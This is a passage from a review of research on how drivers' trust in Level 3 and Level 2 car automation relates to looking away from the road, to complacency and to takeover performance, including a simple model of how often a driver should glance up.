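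The two gaze results also differ less in size than in p-value. Over the whole drive, the groups differed by roughly 0.7 standard deviations in gaze at the video and 0.5 in gaze at the road. A study with 24 people in each group would miss a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations more than half the time.

The difference in trust scores between the two groups was smaller after the drive than before it, and by the last ten minutes the high-trust group was no longer clearly worse at braking for pedestrians. Perhaps the wary drivers came to trust the car and started watching the videos too. But the trust scores would probably have converged anyway, because people who score unusually high or low on a questionnaire partly by chance tend to score closer to the average the next time.

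The choice of video had a clearer effect (p = 0.008) on how long people looked at the road than trust did. Variety shows, which a separate panel of ten people had rated as more interesting, held drivers' attention better than the news. Zhang and colleagues assigned the videos at random, so there is good evidence that the choice of video caused this difference. They did not assign trust, so the trusting drivers may have differed from the others in many other ways.

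### With nothing else to look at

Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, studied drivers without giving them a non-driving task. Thirty-four people in eastern France drove a simulator built around a real Peugeot 308. Its Level 3 automation switched on and off along a route with country roads, roadworks, a motorway and a traffic jam. A tablet displayed the speed limit, upcoming obstacles and how well the car could perceive its surroundings. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and afterwards rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

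In Cai and colleagues' study, the share of time people spent looking through the windscreen did not differ significantly between automated and manual driving. When the automation was on, they looked at the tablet more and at the speedometer only about a third as much. Cai and colleagues contrast their set-up with earlier studies in which people had other things to do. In one of these, on public roads, drivers directed 41% of their gaze at the road during automated driving and 75% during manual driving. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the looking away at Level 3 depends on having something else to look at.

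Trust did not predict how long people looked at the road while the automation was driving. If anything, the estimate suggested that people with higher trust looked at it for longer (p = 0.15). They also looked at the tablet for longer, which Cai and colleagues interpret as attention moving to "secondary tasks" as trust grows. But the tablet displayed information about the car and the road, so looking at it was a way of monitoring both.

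The published equation doesn't support a steady increase either. Its linear term for trust is close to zero (0.02), and its squared term is 0.18. It predicts that time on the tablet will be 0.20 units higher than an average driver's when trust is one standard deviation above average (0.02 + 0.18), and 0.16 units higher when trust is one standard deviation below (−0.02 + 0.18). Sceptical drivers are therefore predicted to look at the tablet almost as much as trusting ones, perhaps to check up on the car.

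Even this pattern may be partly due to chance. Cai and colleagues report 78 tests of whether trust predicts some aspect of gaze. Eight are significant, when about four would be expected if trust had no effect. Seven of the eight concern the tablet. The eighth, which found that trusting drivers took longer to first look at the central mirror, is the only sign that they monitored less. Cai and colleagues also write that trusting drivers paid less attention to the speedometer, but none of their speedometer tests was significant.

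This study is weak evidence against a link between trust and looking away because, according to Cai and colleagues, participants had to stay focused on driving even when the automation was on, which a Level 3 driver doesn't have to do. Drivers who trusted the automation might have behaved quite differently if they'd had a phone.

### Drivers who would sleep

Wörle and Metz studied sleep because participants in their simulator unexpectedly dozed off. The 30 drivers appear to be the same people whose six sessions in a Level 3 car provided evidence on whether trust grows with use. The researchers designed two of the drives to be dull, with fog and little traffic. One began at six in the morning, after participants had slept at most four hours. Scalp electrodes recorded whether they fell asleep.

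After the first drive, 17 of the 30 participants said they would sleep at least occasionally if their own car had the system. After the sixth, 15 said so. During the two dull drives, 12 of the 17 who were initially willing to sleep fell asleep at least once, compared with 2 of the other 13.

| Median | Unwilling, drive 1 | Unwilling, drive 6 | Willing, drive 1 | Willing, drive 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
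| Trust (1–5) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Gaze on the windscreen | 34% | 20% | 19% | 11% |
| Time on non-driving tasks | 62% | 87% | 89% | 93% |

The willing group looked at the road significantly less in both drives. Its trust was significantly higher after the sixth drive, and the difference after the first fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). This is the best evidence at Level 3 that drivers who trust more look away more, because these drivers had other things to do and permission to do them. But the groups' trust differed by at most half a point on a five-point scale, while the willing group looked at the road little more than half as much as the other group. The difference in trust alone may not explain such a large difference in gaze.

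After the first drive, 11 of the willing drivers correctly answered that sleeping was not allowed, three thought it was, and three didn't know. Wörle and Metz conclude that sleeping was a deliberate choice, partly because the willing drivers were no more likely than the others to say that the automation made them tired. That fits what people said they would do, but it is less convincing for the sleep the electrodes recorded, because someone who dozes off at dawn after a four-hour night has not necessarily decided to.

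The researchers also interviewed 22 of the participants, and only seven said they would sleep in a real Level 3 car. Wörle and Metz suggest that people were less candid with an interviewer. Some set conditions, such as light traffic or a passenger who could wake them. One would sleep on a route the car had already driven many times without requesting a takeover, and relying on uneventful trips like this comes close to over-trust.

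Other answers suggest that some people would sleep despite knowing the danger. Of the 22, only one said clearly that a sleeping driver could respond properly to a takeover request, and three said it depended on how deeply the driver was asleep. Even if all four were among the seven who would sleep, the remaining three would sleep while believing they couldn't respond properly. They may have expected that no request would come, or accepted the risk.

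Drivers' confidence in themselves may matter as well as their trust in the car. One participant was a paramedic used to napping on call and getting up quickly. When heavy rain forced a takeover during the early-morning drive, observers found errors in 4 of 11 takeovers by willing drivers who had been asleep, and in 7 of 10 by unwilling drivers who had been awake. These numbers are too small to show that the willing drivers' confidence was justified, and the drivers had 15 seconds to respond in a situation designed not to be critical. But the results suggest that the willing drivers may differ from the others in ways unrelated to trust.

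### Eight examiners who kept watching

Bazilinskyy and colleagues observed people who were free to look away from the road but did not. Their hidden-driver study put professional driving assessors from the Dutch licensing authority, who train new examiners, in real traffic jams. The researchers told them that while the automation was active, they did not need to keep their hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals or eyes on the road. The analysis covers eight assessors, who thought aloud as they travelled.

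The assessors went on checking the mirrors and the traffic. One said that "hands-off, brain-off" didn't work for him. Another trusted the car to stay in its lane but kept watching anyway, so a driver can trust the car and still monitor it. Video from inside the car showed a few lapses, such as one assessor briefly checking his phone. The assessors also took control 43 times without a takeover request, often because the car was driving slowly or leaving a gap that would annoy other drivers.

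Their profession is an obvious explanation. One assessor attributed his alertness to professional habit, and another said that ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less. Bazilinskyy and colleagues treat the assessors' behaviour as the standard a driving test might require, not as a prediction of what most people would do.

The assessors also had little uninterrupted time for other activities. Sessions lasted about 73 minutes on average, but the car issued a takeover request roughly every seven minutes. Including takeovers they initiated themselves, the assessors resumed control about every four and a half minutes. Someone who expects to be interrupted that soon may find it easier to keep watching the road than to start a film. The assessors also had to take over whenever the navigation indicated a motorway exit, which gave them a reason to follow the journey.

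The study is weaker still as a test of trust in automation. The participants sat in the back of the car, behind a partition with a screen that showed the road ahead. The researchers had told them it was a "Wizard-of-Oz" vehicle, so anyone who understood the term knew that a person was driving. Participants were also asked to think aloud about the drive, which encourages people to pay attention to it. The researchers did not measure gaze, and their conclusions about monitoring come mainly from the assessors' comments, which a language model sorted into themes.

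Even so, the assessors show that permission to look away is not always enough to make people do it. Their behaviour fits that of the Drive Pilot users who felt unable to turn away from the road, and those users were not examiners. Both groups were new to the system, so their behaviour does not show how long such caution lasts.

### Level 2 cars on everyday journeys

Field trials in Level 2 cars follow drivers for longer. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) reports on a four-week trial in which 29 people used Volvo's Pilot Assist, which controls the car's speed and keeps it centred in its lane. The paper comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. The researchers recorded how often drivers were handling and looking at something else,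 or had both hands off the wheel.

In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to take their hands off the wheel or be distracted with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually. In two of the three groups, this behaviour with Pilot Assist had become more likely since the first two weeks. In the third group it was common from the start, which Reagan and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that these drivers spent much of their time in conditions where the system worked well. The analysis compares periods of use, not levels of trust, so rising trust is only one possible reason for the change. It also combines hands-free driving with distraction, although a driver with no hands on the wheel may be watching the road closely.

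Interviews address trust more directly, but they depend on what people will admit. Wörle and Metz describe a study of 103 Tesla users, 15 of whom said they had let their minds wander or driven while tired with the automation on. Another 21 said they had found ways to keep their hands off the wheel, such as hanging a weight on it.

These findings may not apply to Level 3. People who watch videos in a Level 2 car may trust it more, but they may also be more willing to break rules in general. At Level 3, watching the same video is allowed, so cautious and law-abiding drivers can do it too. That could weaken the link between trust and looking away, since even people with modest trust would look away. It could also strengthen the link, because without the rule, distrust would be the main reason for drivers to keep watching the road.

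### What causes what

If trusting drivers do look away more, trust may be the cause, because a driver who expects the car to cope can spare attention for something else. But looking away could also keep trust high. A driver absorbed in a film has little attention left for doubts, and doesn't see the late braking or drifting that might have raised them. A liking for technology could also produce both, by making people more likely to rate the car highly and to use a screen.

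Zhang and colleagues seem to have formed the two groups from questionnaires completed before the drive, in which case the videos could not have caused the difference in trust. However, none of the participants had ever used an automated car, so their answers must have reflected a general attitude to automation, which is hard to distinguish from a liking for technology. The difference in video watching corresponds to a correlation with trust of about 0.3. Even if trust had no effect, a liking for technology would produce this correlation if it correlated at about 0.55 with both trust and video watching (0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.3).

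Survey researchers can deal with part of this problem by comparing what each driver does with and without automation. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023) asked owners of Level 2 cars how often they texted, read or watched videos with the automation on and when driving by hand (*Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers*). If someone texts equally often in both cases, trust in the automation can't explain the habit.

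Researchers can test whether being absorbed in a task makes drivers doubt the car less by assigning tasks and then asking about trust. Morales-Alvarez, Smirnov and colleagues (2020) did this in *Vehicle Automation Field Test* with 13 drivers on a closed track in Germany. The car kept itself in its lane at 60 km/h while participants had no task, read tongue-twisters aloud from a phone or typed them. They looked up at the road least often while typing, but only three reported trusting the car in that condition, compared with six while reading and 11 with no task.

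*Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology* (Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues, 2021) also found lower trust when participants were given a distracting task. The study put 14 people in a Toyota fitted with openpilot, an add-on system that steers and controls speed. At 50 km/h, their average trust on a scale from 0 to 5 was 4.15 with no task and 2.69 when they had to type a text backwards.

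If absorption suppressed doubt, trust should have been highest during typing, but it was lowest in both experiments. Perhaps people felt more exposed when they couldn't watch the car. They may also have thought the question was whether they would be comfortable typing in such a car, which is a stricter test than whether it steers well. Neither experiment rules out an effect of longer absorption, because each stretch of automated driving lasted only about half a minute and a tongue-twister doesn't absorb people as a film might. Both cars were also below Level 3.

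Gaze can also change when trust does not. Participants in the Toyota who named colours on a phone glanced up about 15 times a minute at 30 km/h and 20 times a minute at 50 km/h, but their reported trust did not differ significantly. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues suggest that the higher speed may have felt riskier, although they did not measure perceived risk. Danger can change trust and gaze together. In the simulator study, drivers trusted the car less and watched less video when it rained and the car swerved.

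Among the drivers in Wörle and Metz's study who were unwilling to sleep, gaze on the road fell from 34% to 20% between the first and sixth drives and time on other activities rose from 62% to 87%, yet median trust stayed at 4 out of 5. This is another reason to be cautious about attributing distraction to trust. A median on such a short scale could hide a small rise in trust, but boredom, practice at switching between the road and a screen, or getting used to being allowed to look away could have changed the drivers' behaviour just as much.

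## Complacency: why monitoring fades

People tend to monitor an automated system less the longer it works well. In the six-session simulator study, this happened even among drivers whose median trust rating stayed the same. Aviation researchers often attribute such changes to complacency, which is most usefully defined as monitoring an automated system less than its actual failure rate warrants. The term fits awkwardly at Level 3 because the driver is allowed to stop monitoring altogether.

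### From the cockpit to the car

Complacency was first described as a state of mind. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite a 1976 paper by Billings and others that defines it as self-satisfaction that leads to a lack of vigilance, often because someone assumes without good reason that the system is working. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation-safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes a 1981 paper in which Wiener says that experience, training and knowledge ought to prevent accidents but also contribute to complacency.

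*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the experiment that made complacency measurable. Forty people used a flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants had to catch themselves. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

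After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation with variable reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently regardless of the automation's reliability, so poor monitoring depended on having something else to do. The constant condition included automation that was consistently bad, so monitoring seems to depend on how consistent the automation is as well as how good it is.

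Much like Level 2 drivers, these participants had to catch what the automation missed. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* describes the same change of role in cars, from operating a system to supervising it. A Level 3 driver has steady automation and another task, but no duty to supervise.

In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They linked it to automation bias, which leads people to follow a decision aid's bad advice or to do nothing because the aid gave no alert. A Level 3 driver who sees a stopped lorry but waits for the car's alert before acting would be making the second error. They gave attention the central role in both complacency and automation bias, which leaves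 open why attention shifts away.

### What could draw attention away

People may monitor less because each uneventful hour lowers their estimate of how often the automation fails, perhaps by more than so little evidence warrants. If so, monitoring should fade while the automation performs well, rise after a failure, and stay higher until another run of good performance lowers it again. Automation whose reliability varies should keep people watching, as it did in a 1993 study.

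*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) supports this explanation with a computer simulation of a network that learns. The model reproduced the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability, and the effects of task complexity and of occasionally handing control back to the person. Learning is therefore enough to explain these results, though other explanations might also account for them.

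Learning explains the results of the swerving-car experiment less well. Ebinger and colleagues found that drivers' monitoring rose as soon as a failure started and fell as soon as it ended. If drivers had learned that the car might swerve, they should have kept watching for a while after the failure ended. They seem to have responded mainly to what the car was doing at that moment.

People may also learn a habit instead of a belief. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite a 2019 study by Miller and Boyle in which drivers who had used lane-keeping assistance kept taking long glances away from the road after returning to manual control. Trust in the assistance can't easily explain those glances, because the assistance was no longer steering.

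Monitoring may instead fade because drivers find something more rewarding than watching the road. If so, it should fade only when they have an alternative, and fade more when the alternative is attractive, whatever they think of the car. The single-task result from 1993 supports this, as does the finding in Dalian that variety shows kept drivers' eyes off the road more than the news did. Drivers need not be making a mistake when they look away. *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation* (Jokinen et al., 2021) models the driver as a rational agent who divides limited attention between the road and an in-car task, while uncertain about whichever one is out of view.

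But drivers can stop paying attention to the road even when no other task distracts them. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite a 2011 study by Vollrath and others in which drivers using adaptive cruise control did not take on more secondary tasks but still reacted late in critical situations.

Watching for rare events is hard to sustain. Mackworth studied this in the 1940s and 1950s, in research that began with radar operators. According to *Underload on the Road* (2021), people get worse at detecting infrequent signals mostly in the first 15 minutes, then level off for the next 30 to 90. The decline is more likely when the task is undemanding and the signals are rare, as they tend to be when a driver supervises a good car on an empty motorway. If this is why monitoring fades, monitoring should fade even in drivers who distrust the car and have nothing else to do.

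Researchers disagree about why monitoring fades. Robertson and others proposed in 1997 that people become mindless and withdraw their effort. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, tested this with ratings of mental workload and stress on two types of task, and concluded that sustained watching takes effort that people can't keep up. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that people's capacity for attention shrinks when they have little to do. If Young and Stanton are right, a podcast might help a driver stay attentive, but if watching is already hard work, it would compete for the driver's attention.

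Vigilance decline does not seem to be the main explanation for the 1993 experiment's results, because participants who only monitored did well throughout sessions long enough for a decline to appear. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (2017), which measured the brain's electrical responses, also suggests a change too quick for slow fatigue to be the only cause. Even so, vigilance decline may start a loss of attention that another task then completes. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (2021) describes people in this state as prone to distraction and drowsiness, and likely to turn to non-driving tasks. Camera recordings could therefore show a driver picking up a phone without showing that 15 minutes of tedium led to it.

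Automation also removes information. A driver reading a book with their hands off the wheel doesn't see the car start to wander or feel it through the wheel, as they would when steering. If this loss of feedback causes monitoring to fade, restoring some of it should improve monitoring even if the driver's trust stays the same.

Losing feedback can also keep a driver from correcting a mistaken belief. Suppose a car occasionally drifts for five seconds before correcting itself. A driver who glances up every 10 seconds catches half of the drifts, while one who glances up every 100 seconds catches one in 20. The car seems much steadier to the second driver, who might reasonably decide to look up even less.

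Finally, drivers may misunderstand what the car can do. They would then stop watching in the situations they are wrong about, and start again once corrected. Such errors could develop with use, as with the Drive Pilot users who forgot limits they had not encountered on the road. But use can also correct them. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios report that in Metz and others' road test of a prototype Level 3 car, drivers understood the system more accurately with repeated drives. Misunderstanding also can't be the whole explanation if experts, who presumably know a system's limits, become complacent too.

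### How often it pays to look

A simple model shows how several of these explanations are connected. Suppose a driver looks up every T seconds, and each look imposes a burden c, either effort or interruption to a film. Hazards that the car neither handles nor warns about occur at random at a rate of λ per second, and each second of delay in noticing one adds harm L, measured on the same scale as c.

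Looking costs c/T per second on average. A hazard is equally likely to appear at any point between two looks, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 seconds on average, and delay costs λLT/2 per second. The total is:

c/T + λLT/2

Looking more often raises the first cost and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval between looks:

T = √(2c/(λL))

Suppose a car meets one unannounced hazard per 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, and a one-second delay in noticing it is as bad as 7,200 looks. The best interval between looks is then √(2 × 360,000 ÷ 7,200), or 10 seconds. A driver who underestimates the hazard rate a hundredfold, and expects one hazard in 10,000 hours, will look every 100 seconds. That is one-tenth as often, because the best interval grows with the square root of the expected time between hazards.

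| Over 100 hours | Looking every 10 seconds | Looking every 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of looks, and their cost | 36,000 | 3,600 |
| Average delay in noticing the hazard | 5 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Cost of the delay | 36,000 | 360,000 |
| Total cost | 72,000 | 363,600 |

The mistaken driver's total cost is about five times the minimum, but they believe they are doing very well. They expect only 0.01 hazards in 100 hours, so they estimate the cost of delay at 3,600 and the total at 7,200.

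The formula also shows why we can't identify over-trust from gaze alone. The interval depends on the three quantities only through c/(λL), so a driver will look one-tenth as often if they think hazards are 100 times rarer, if they find looking 100 times more burdensome, or if they think delay does a hundredth of the harm. An eye tracker would record the same thing in each case, but only the first is necessarily a belief about how often the car fails.

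Looking up inconveniences only the driver, but a crash can also harm people in other cars. If the total harm from looking up late is four times what the driver takes into account, the best interval between looks for everyone is half the one the driver would choose.

The formula's weakest assumption is that every second of delay is equally bad. That may be roughly right for a slow drift, but when a stopped vehicle appears ahead, the driver must look up in time to brake. Suppose the driver has two seconds to do so, and any later look is useless. Someone who looks up every 10 seconds then avoids 20% of these crashes, and someone who looks up every 100 seconds avoids 2%.

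With a deadline of w seconds and a crash that does harm D, each look prevents λwD of harm on average, as long as looks are at least w seconds apart. If that is more than c, the driver should look every w seconds, and if it is less, they should never look. Occasional glances are never the best policy for this kind of hazard, and near the threshold a small error in estimating λ could move a driver from constant checking to none. Real traffic contains both kinds of hazard, so actual behaviour would probably fall somewhere in between.

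### Why complacency needs a benchmark

Suppose two drivers both look up every 100 seconds. One is in the car above, which misses a hazard every 100 hours, and the other is in a car that misses one every 10,000 hours. With everything else unchanged, the first driver looks far too rarely and the second looks exactly as often as they should. The second will still take 50 seconds on average to notice a hazard, and may crash. A crash or a missed failure therefore does not by itself show that the driver was complacent.

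Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that checking a reliable system only rarely may be the best use of limited attention, so researchers must first work out how often a person should look. Without that benchmark, calling someone complacent merely blames them for missing a signal. In a passage quoted by Aerossurance, Moray and Inagaki add that the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

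The objection applies to the 1993 result. People with variable automation caught more failures, but that alone does not show that they divided their attention better. Watching for failures more closely might have made their tracking or fuel management worse, in which case the other group could have had the better strategy overall.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the benchmark for a flight simulation of this kind. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and applied the model to data that other researchers had already published. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, which supports the original finding. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when it should have become less so if the automation's good performance had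 been making them complacent.

In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the best monitoring strategy was the same regardless of the automation's reliability, whereas in the square-root formula, a driver needs to look less often when the car is more reliable. A benchmark depends on which penalties its designers include, so two careful researchers could disagree about whether the same driver was complacent. Having a benchmark is still better than having none, because the researchers could argue about those penalties.

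On the road, nobody can yet calculate how often a Level 3 driver ought to look up, because λ is unknown.

### Whether the word explains anything

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object to the concept of complacency itself. It is their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that passes for a scientific explanation. They argue that folk models replace one label with another without breaking the problem into things researchers can measure. They also argue that no result could prove these models wrong, and that people easily stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover. They want researchers to pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to how people perform.

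A railway near miss illustrates the complaint that "complacency" labels behaviour without explaining it. On 14 May 2015, a train nearly hit track workers close to Bessacarr in northern England. According to Aerossurance, the team agreed that complacency was a factor. They had walked back from the work site earlier while trains were running, nothing had happened, and they assumed the same would be true after lunch. That experience explains their decision and suggests a remedy, and calling it "complacency" adds only disapproval.

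Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, argues that complacency can become a circular explanation. Investigators say that a crew lost situation awareness, their grasp of what was going on around them, because they were complacent, and then cite that loss as evidence of complacency. Dekker worries more that such terms end up in court, and he describes the prosecution of an operator for having "lost situation awareness" before an accident that killed two people. A Level 3 driver could face a similar accusation after a silent failure, even if they had been reading a book as the rules allow.

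Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008), in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, reply that researchers can measure these three concepts through behaviour, bodily signals and self-reports, and can model them on a computer. They add that the concepts are distinct from performance and that evidence can disprove claims about them. For trust, this is a good answer to the charge of circularity, because a researcher can measure a driver's trust before anything goes wrong, predict from it that the driver will respond late, and turn out to be mistaken.

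The reply gives less support to complacency, which is not one of the three concepts it defends. The wider dispute continues in *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025), which accuses de Winter and Eisma of cherry-picking for citing Dekker and Hollnagel's critique, but that exchange is also about situation awareness.

Complacency can be a testable description if there is a benchmark for how often a driver should look. For example, the claim that a driver looked every 100 seconds when every 10 would have been best could be shown to be false. But Dekker and Hollnagel are right that such a description does not explain why the driver looked so rarely.

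One way to meet their demand for measurable parts is to model each driver separately. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, had 16 people drive a simulated Level 3 car through a town with construction zones. Participants rated their trust, mental workload and the risk of an accident at intersections. In the model, each rating follows an equation such as:

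T(k+1) = aT(k) + bd(k) + c

Here T(k) is trust at second k, and d(k) is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The numbers a, b and c differ from driver to driver, and c is now a constant. The model predicts that a driver will keep the automation on if trust or workload is above that driver's threshold for it, or if perceived risk is below that driver's threshold for risk.

For most of Jeevanandam and Jain's participants, trust, perceived risk or both accounted for the choice to switch the automation off or leave it on, and workload mattered for only one. Two drivers might therefore look equally complacent when one trusts the car and the other just finds the road quiet. But the evidence is thin. They fitted 12 parameters for each person and tested them on the same drive, so they have not shown that the model predicts new behaviour. They also told participants to pay attention and gave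 them no other task, which they suggest is why workload mattered so little. And the model describes when drivers switch the automation off, but a driver can leave it on and still watch the road closely.

### When the car promises to warn in time

At Level 3, λ covers only the hazards that the car neither handles nor warns the driver about. If the car handled or warned of every hazard, λ would be zero and the best policy would be never to look at the road. A driver who ignored the road for an hour would then not be complacent, however little they knew about the car. The explanations for fading attention therefore matter only to the extent that the car might fail to handle or warn of a hazard, or that fading attention affects the driver's ability to respond to a warning.

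Drivers learn from experience how far to trust the car's warnings. Each takeover request that arrives in good time gives them reason to expect that the next one will too, but they learn almost nothing about hazards the car can't detect. Frequent requests might even make the car seem more dependable, because drivers repeatedly see it detect its own limits.

Other tasks probably compete more strongly for drivers' attention in Level 3 cars, because drivers no longer have to break a rule to watch a film. The main concern is now whether the film delays their response to a takeover request.

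Vigilance decline matters much less in Level 3 driving, because a takeover request is designed to be hard to miss and the driver need not search for faint signals. But the driving is still tedious, and drivers must stay fit to take over even though they have nothing to monitor. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025), people on monotonous Level 3 drives yawned, blinked slowly and made small restless movements before a conversational AI system began talking to them. Some who kept their eyes forward for long periods also seemed tired or relaxed. Some yawning and slow blinking continued after the conversation began.

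Lost feedback matters most when the vehicle fails without asking the driver to take over. A burst tyre is hard to miss, but a driver might notice a subtler fault, such as a slight pull to one side, only with their hands on the wheel.

Misunderstanding how the car works may be the most dangerous problem at Level 3, because safety depends on what the driver believes about the car's warnings. A driver who thinks the car will warn of every hazard has no reason to watch the road.

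### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Most studies record that monitoring falls over time, which nearly all of these explanations predict. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change one thing during a drive and see whether monitoring changes with it. In a simulator with a film playing and a few silent failures, they could make the following changes:

| Change | Result to look for | Explanation it would support |
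|---|---|---|
| Switch off the film after 20 minutes | Drivers watch the road again at once | Competition |
| Give drivers a short rest outside the car | They detect more failures, then decline again | Vigilance decline |
| Transmit steering movements through the seat | They notice swerves sooner without looking up more | Lost feedback |
| Tell drivers how often the car misses hazards | They look up more from that moment | Wrong model |
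| Have the car miss several hazards, then drive well | They keep looking up for a while, then gradually stop | Learning |

Telling drivers the true failure rate would also correct a mistaken belief they had formed because, by chance, they had experienced few failures. To tell whether drivers formed the belief this way or already held it, researchers would need to ask them to estimate the failure rate before their first drive.

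Another useful test is to vary the car's capabilities. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) examines how repeated exposure and a system's capabilities affect trust, monitoring and responses at Level 2. If monitoring faded equally fast in a capable car and a poor one, that would be strong evidence that drivers were not learning how often the system fails.

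A Level 3 version of the 1993 experiment would vary the share of its limits that the car announces. One group's car could announce a steady 90%, while another's alternated between 80% and 100%, so that both groups met the same number of silent failures overall. If the second group looked up more, the varying reliability of the warnings would be keeping them alert. With 20 limits per driver, as in the six-session study, each person would meet only two silent failures, so the car would have to reach its limits far more often than on a normal commute.

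Researchers could also calculate a benchmark by paying drivers by results. If participants earned points for work on a tablet and lost points for every second they took to notice a hazard, the researchers would know c, λ and L, at least in points. Quadrupling the pay for tablet work should then double the time between looks. If drivers who knew the failure rate still looked up much less often than the benchmark, over-trust could not be the reason.

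## What inattention costs when the driver is needed

Inattention in a Level 3 car is dangerous only when the driver has to act, either because the car has issued a takeover request or because it has failed without one. Most experiments cover takeover requests, but inattention is more dangerous when the car fails without one.

### The steps of a takeover

A driver reading messages on a phone when a takeover request sounds has to notice the signal, look up, put the phone down, take the wheel, understand what is happening on the road and act. Some of these steps overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still working out why the car alerted them. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite road studies, including *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (2023), in which the sequence depended on where drivers were looking and what they were doing with their hands when the request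 came.

Takeover time is the time from the takeover request, or from the event that calls for a response, to the driver's first intervention. Many researchers count an intervention once the driver has turned the wheel two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A startled driver can do either before understanding the situation, so takeover time may leave out this most important step.

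Takeover quality is how well the person drives after taking over. Researchers measure it by, for example, how hard the driver brakes or swerves, or how close the car comes to hitting something. Suppose the lane is closed 300 metres ahead. A driver who wrenches the wheel after 1.5 seconds and cuts in front of a van has a shorter takeover time but worse takeover quality than one who checks the mirror and changes lanes after five seconds.

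### What lengthens a takeover

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The 520 average takeover times ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Some came from Level 2 cars, but most came from Level 3 or above.

The most useful results come from comparisons within the same experiment, where researchers changed one condition and kept the rest the same:

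| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and without a task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic around the car | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
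| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of signal each rest on five or fewer studies.

The largest increase in the table occurs when drivers have more time to take over, and it is not a sign of danger. They use the extra time to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. An earlier review cited in the meta-analysis found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. Another found that more time led to slower but better takeovers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a short takeover time should not necessarily be a design goal.

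Looking at a fixed screen added only about 0.3 seconds to takeover time, while using a handheld device added more than a second. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the request. A phone may therefore delay a takeover mainly because the driver has to put it down, which even a driver who barely trusts the car must do. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent.

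Watching a film on a built-in screen may still be risky. A driver who looks up from the film can touch the brake almost as quickly as one who was watching the road, but may know much less about what is around the car. The meta-analysis did not cover takeover quality, so it cannot show how much worse the distracted driver would handle the next few seconds.

Average takeover times also leave out the drivers most likely to crash. If 19 drivers respond in three seconds and one never responds, the reported average is usually three seconds, because the twentieth driver has no takeover time to include. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results do not support conclusions about how likely a crash is or how much time is safe.

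Using the car may make drivers more trusting and less watchful, but it also teaches them how to respond to a takeover request. Drivers took over one second faster on their second request than on their first, nearly enough to offset the delay caused by using a handheld device. However, a participant who gets a second request within the hour is better prepared than an owner who has not had one for weeks. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the published times probably come from drivers with recent practice.

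### How long attention takes to return

*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2024) reports where drivers looked after a take-over request. Thirty Volvo employees drove a hidden-driver car on a ring road in Gothenburg with speed limits of 70 and 80 km/h. Participants could see the head and shoulders of the person driving from the back seat, whom the researchers described as a safety supervisor. The researchers class the system as roughly Level 4, but participants had the duties of a Level 3 driver and could use their phones while the automation was on.

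Each participant received four requests, each after four to six minutes of automated driving. A tone sounded, and the display behind the steering wheel showed a message and a shrinking bar. The driver then had six seconds to switch off the automation by holding down two buttons on the wheel. The researchers coded each driver's gaze from video, ten times a second, for 30 seconds before and after the request.

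| Moment | Gaze on the road ahead |
|---|---|
| Manual driving, for comparison | about 75% |
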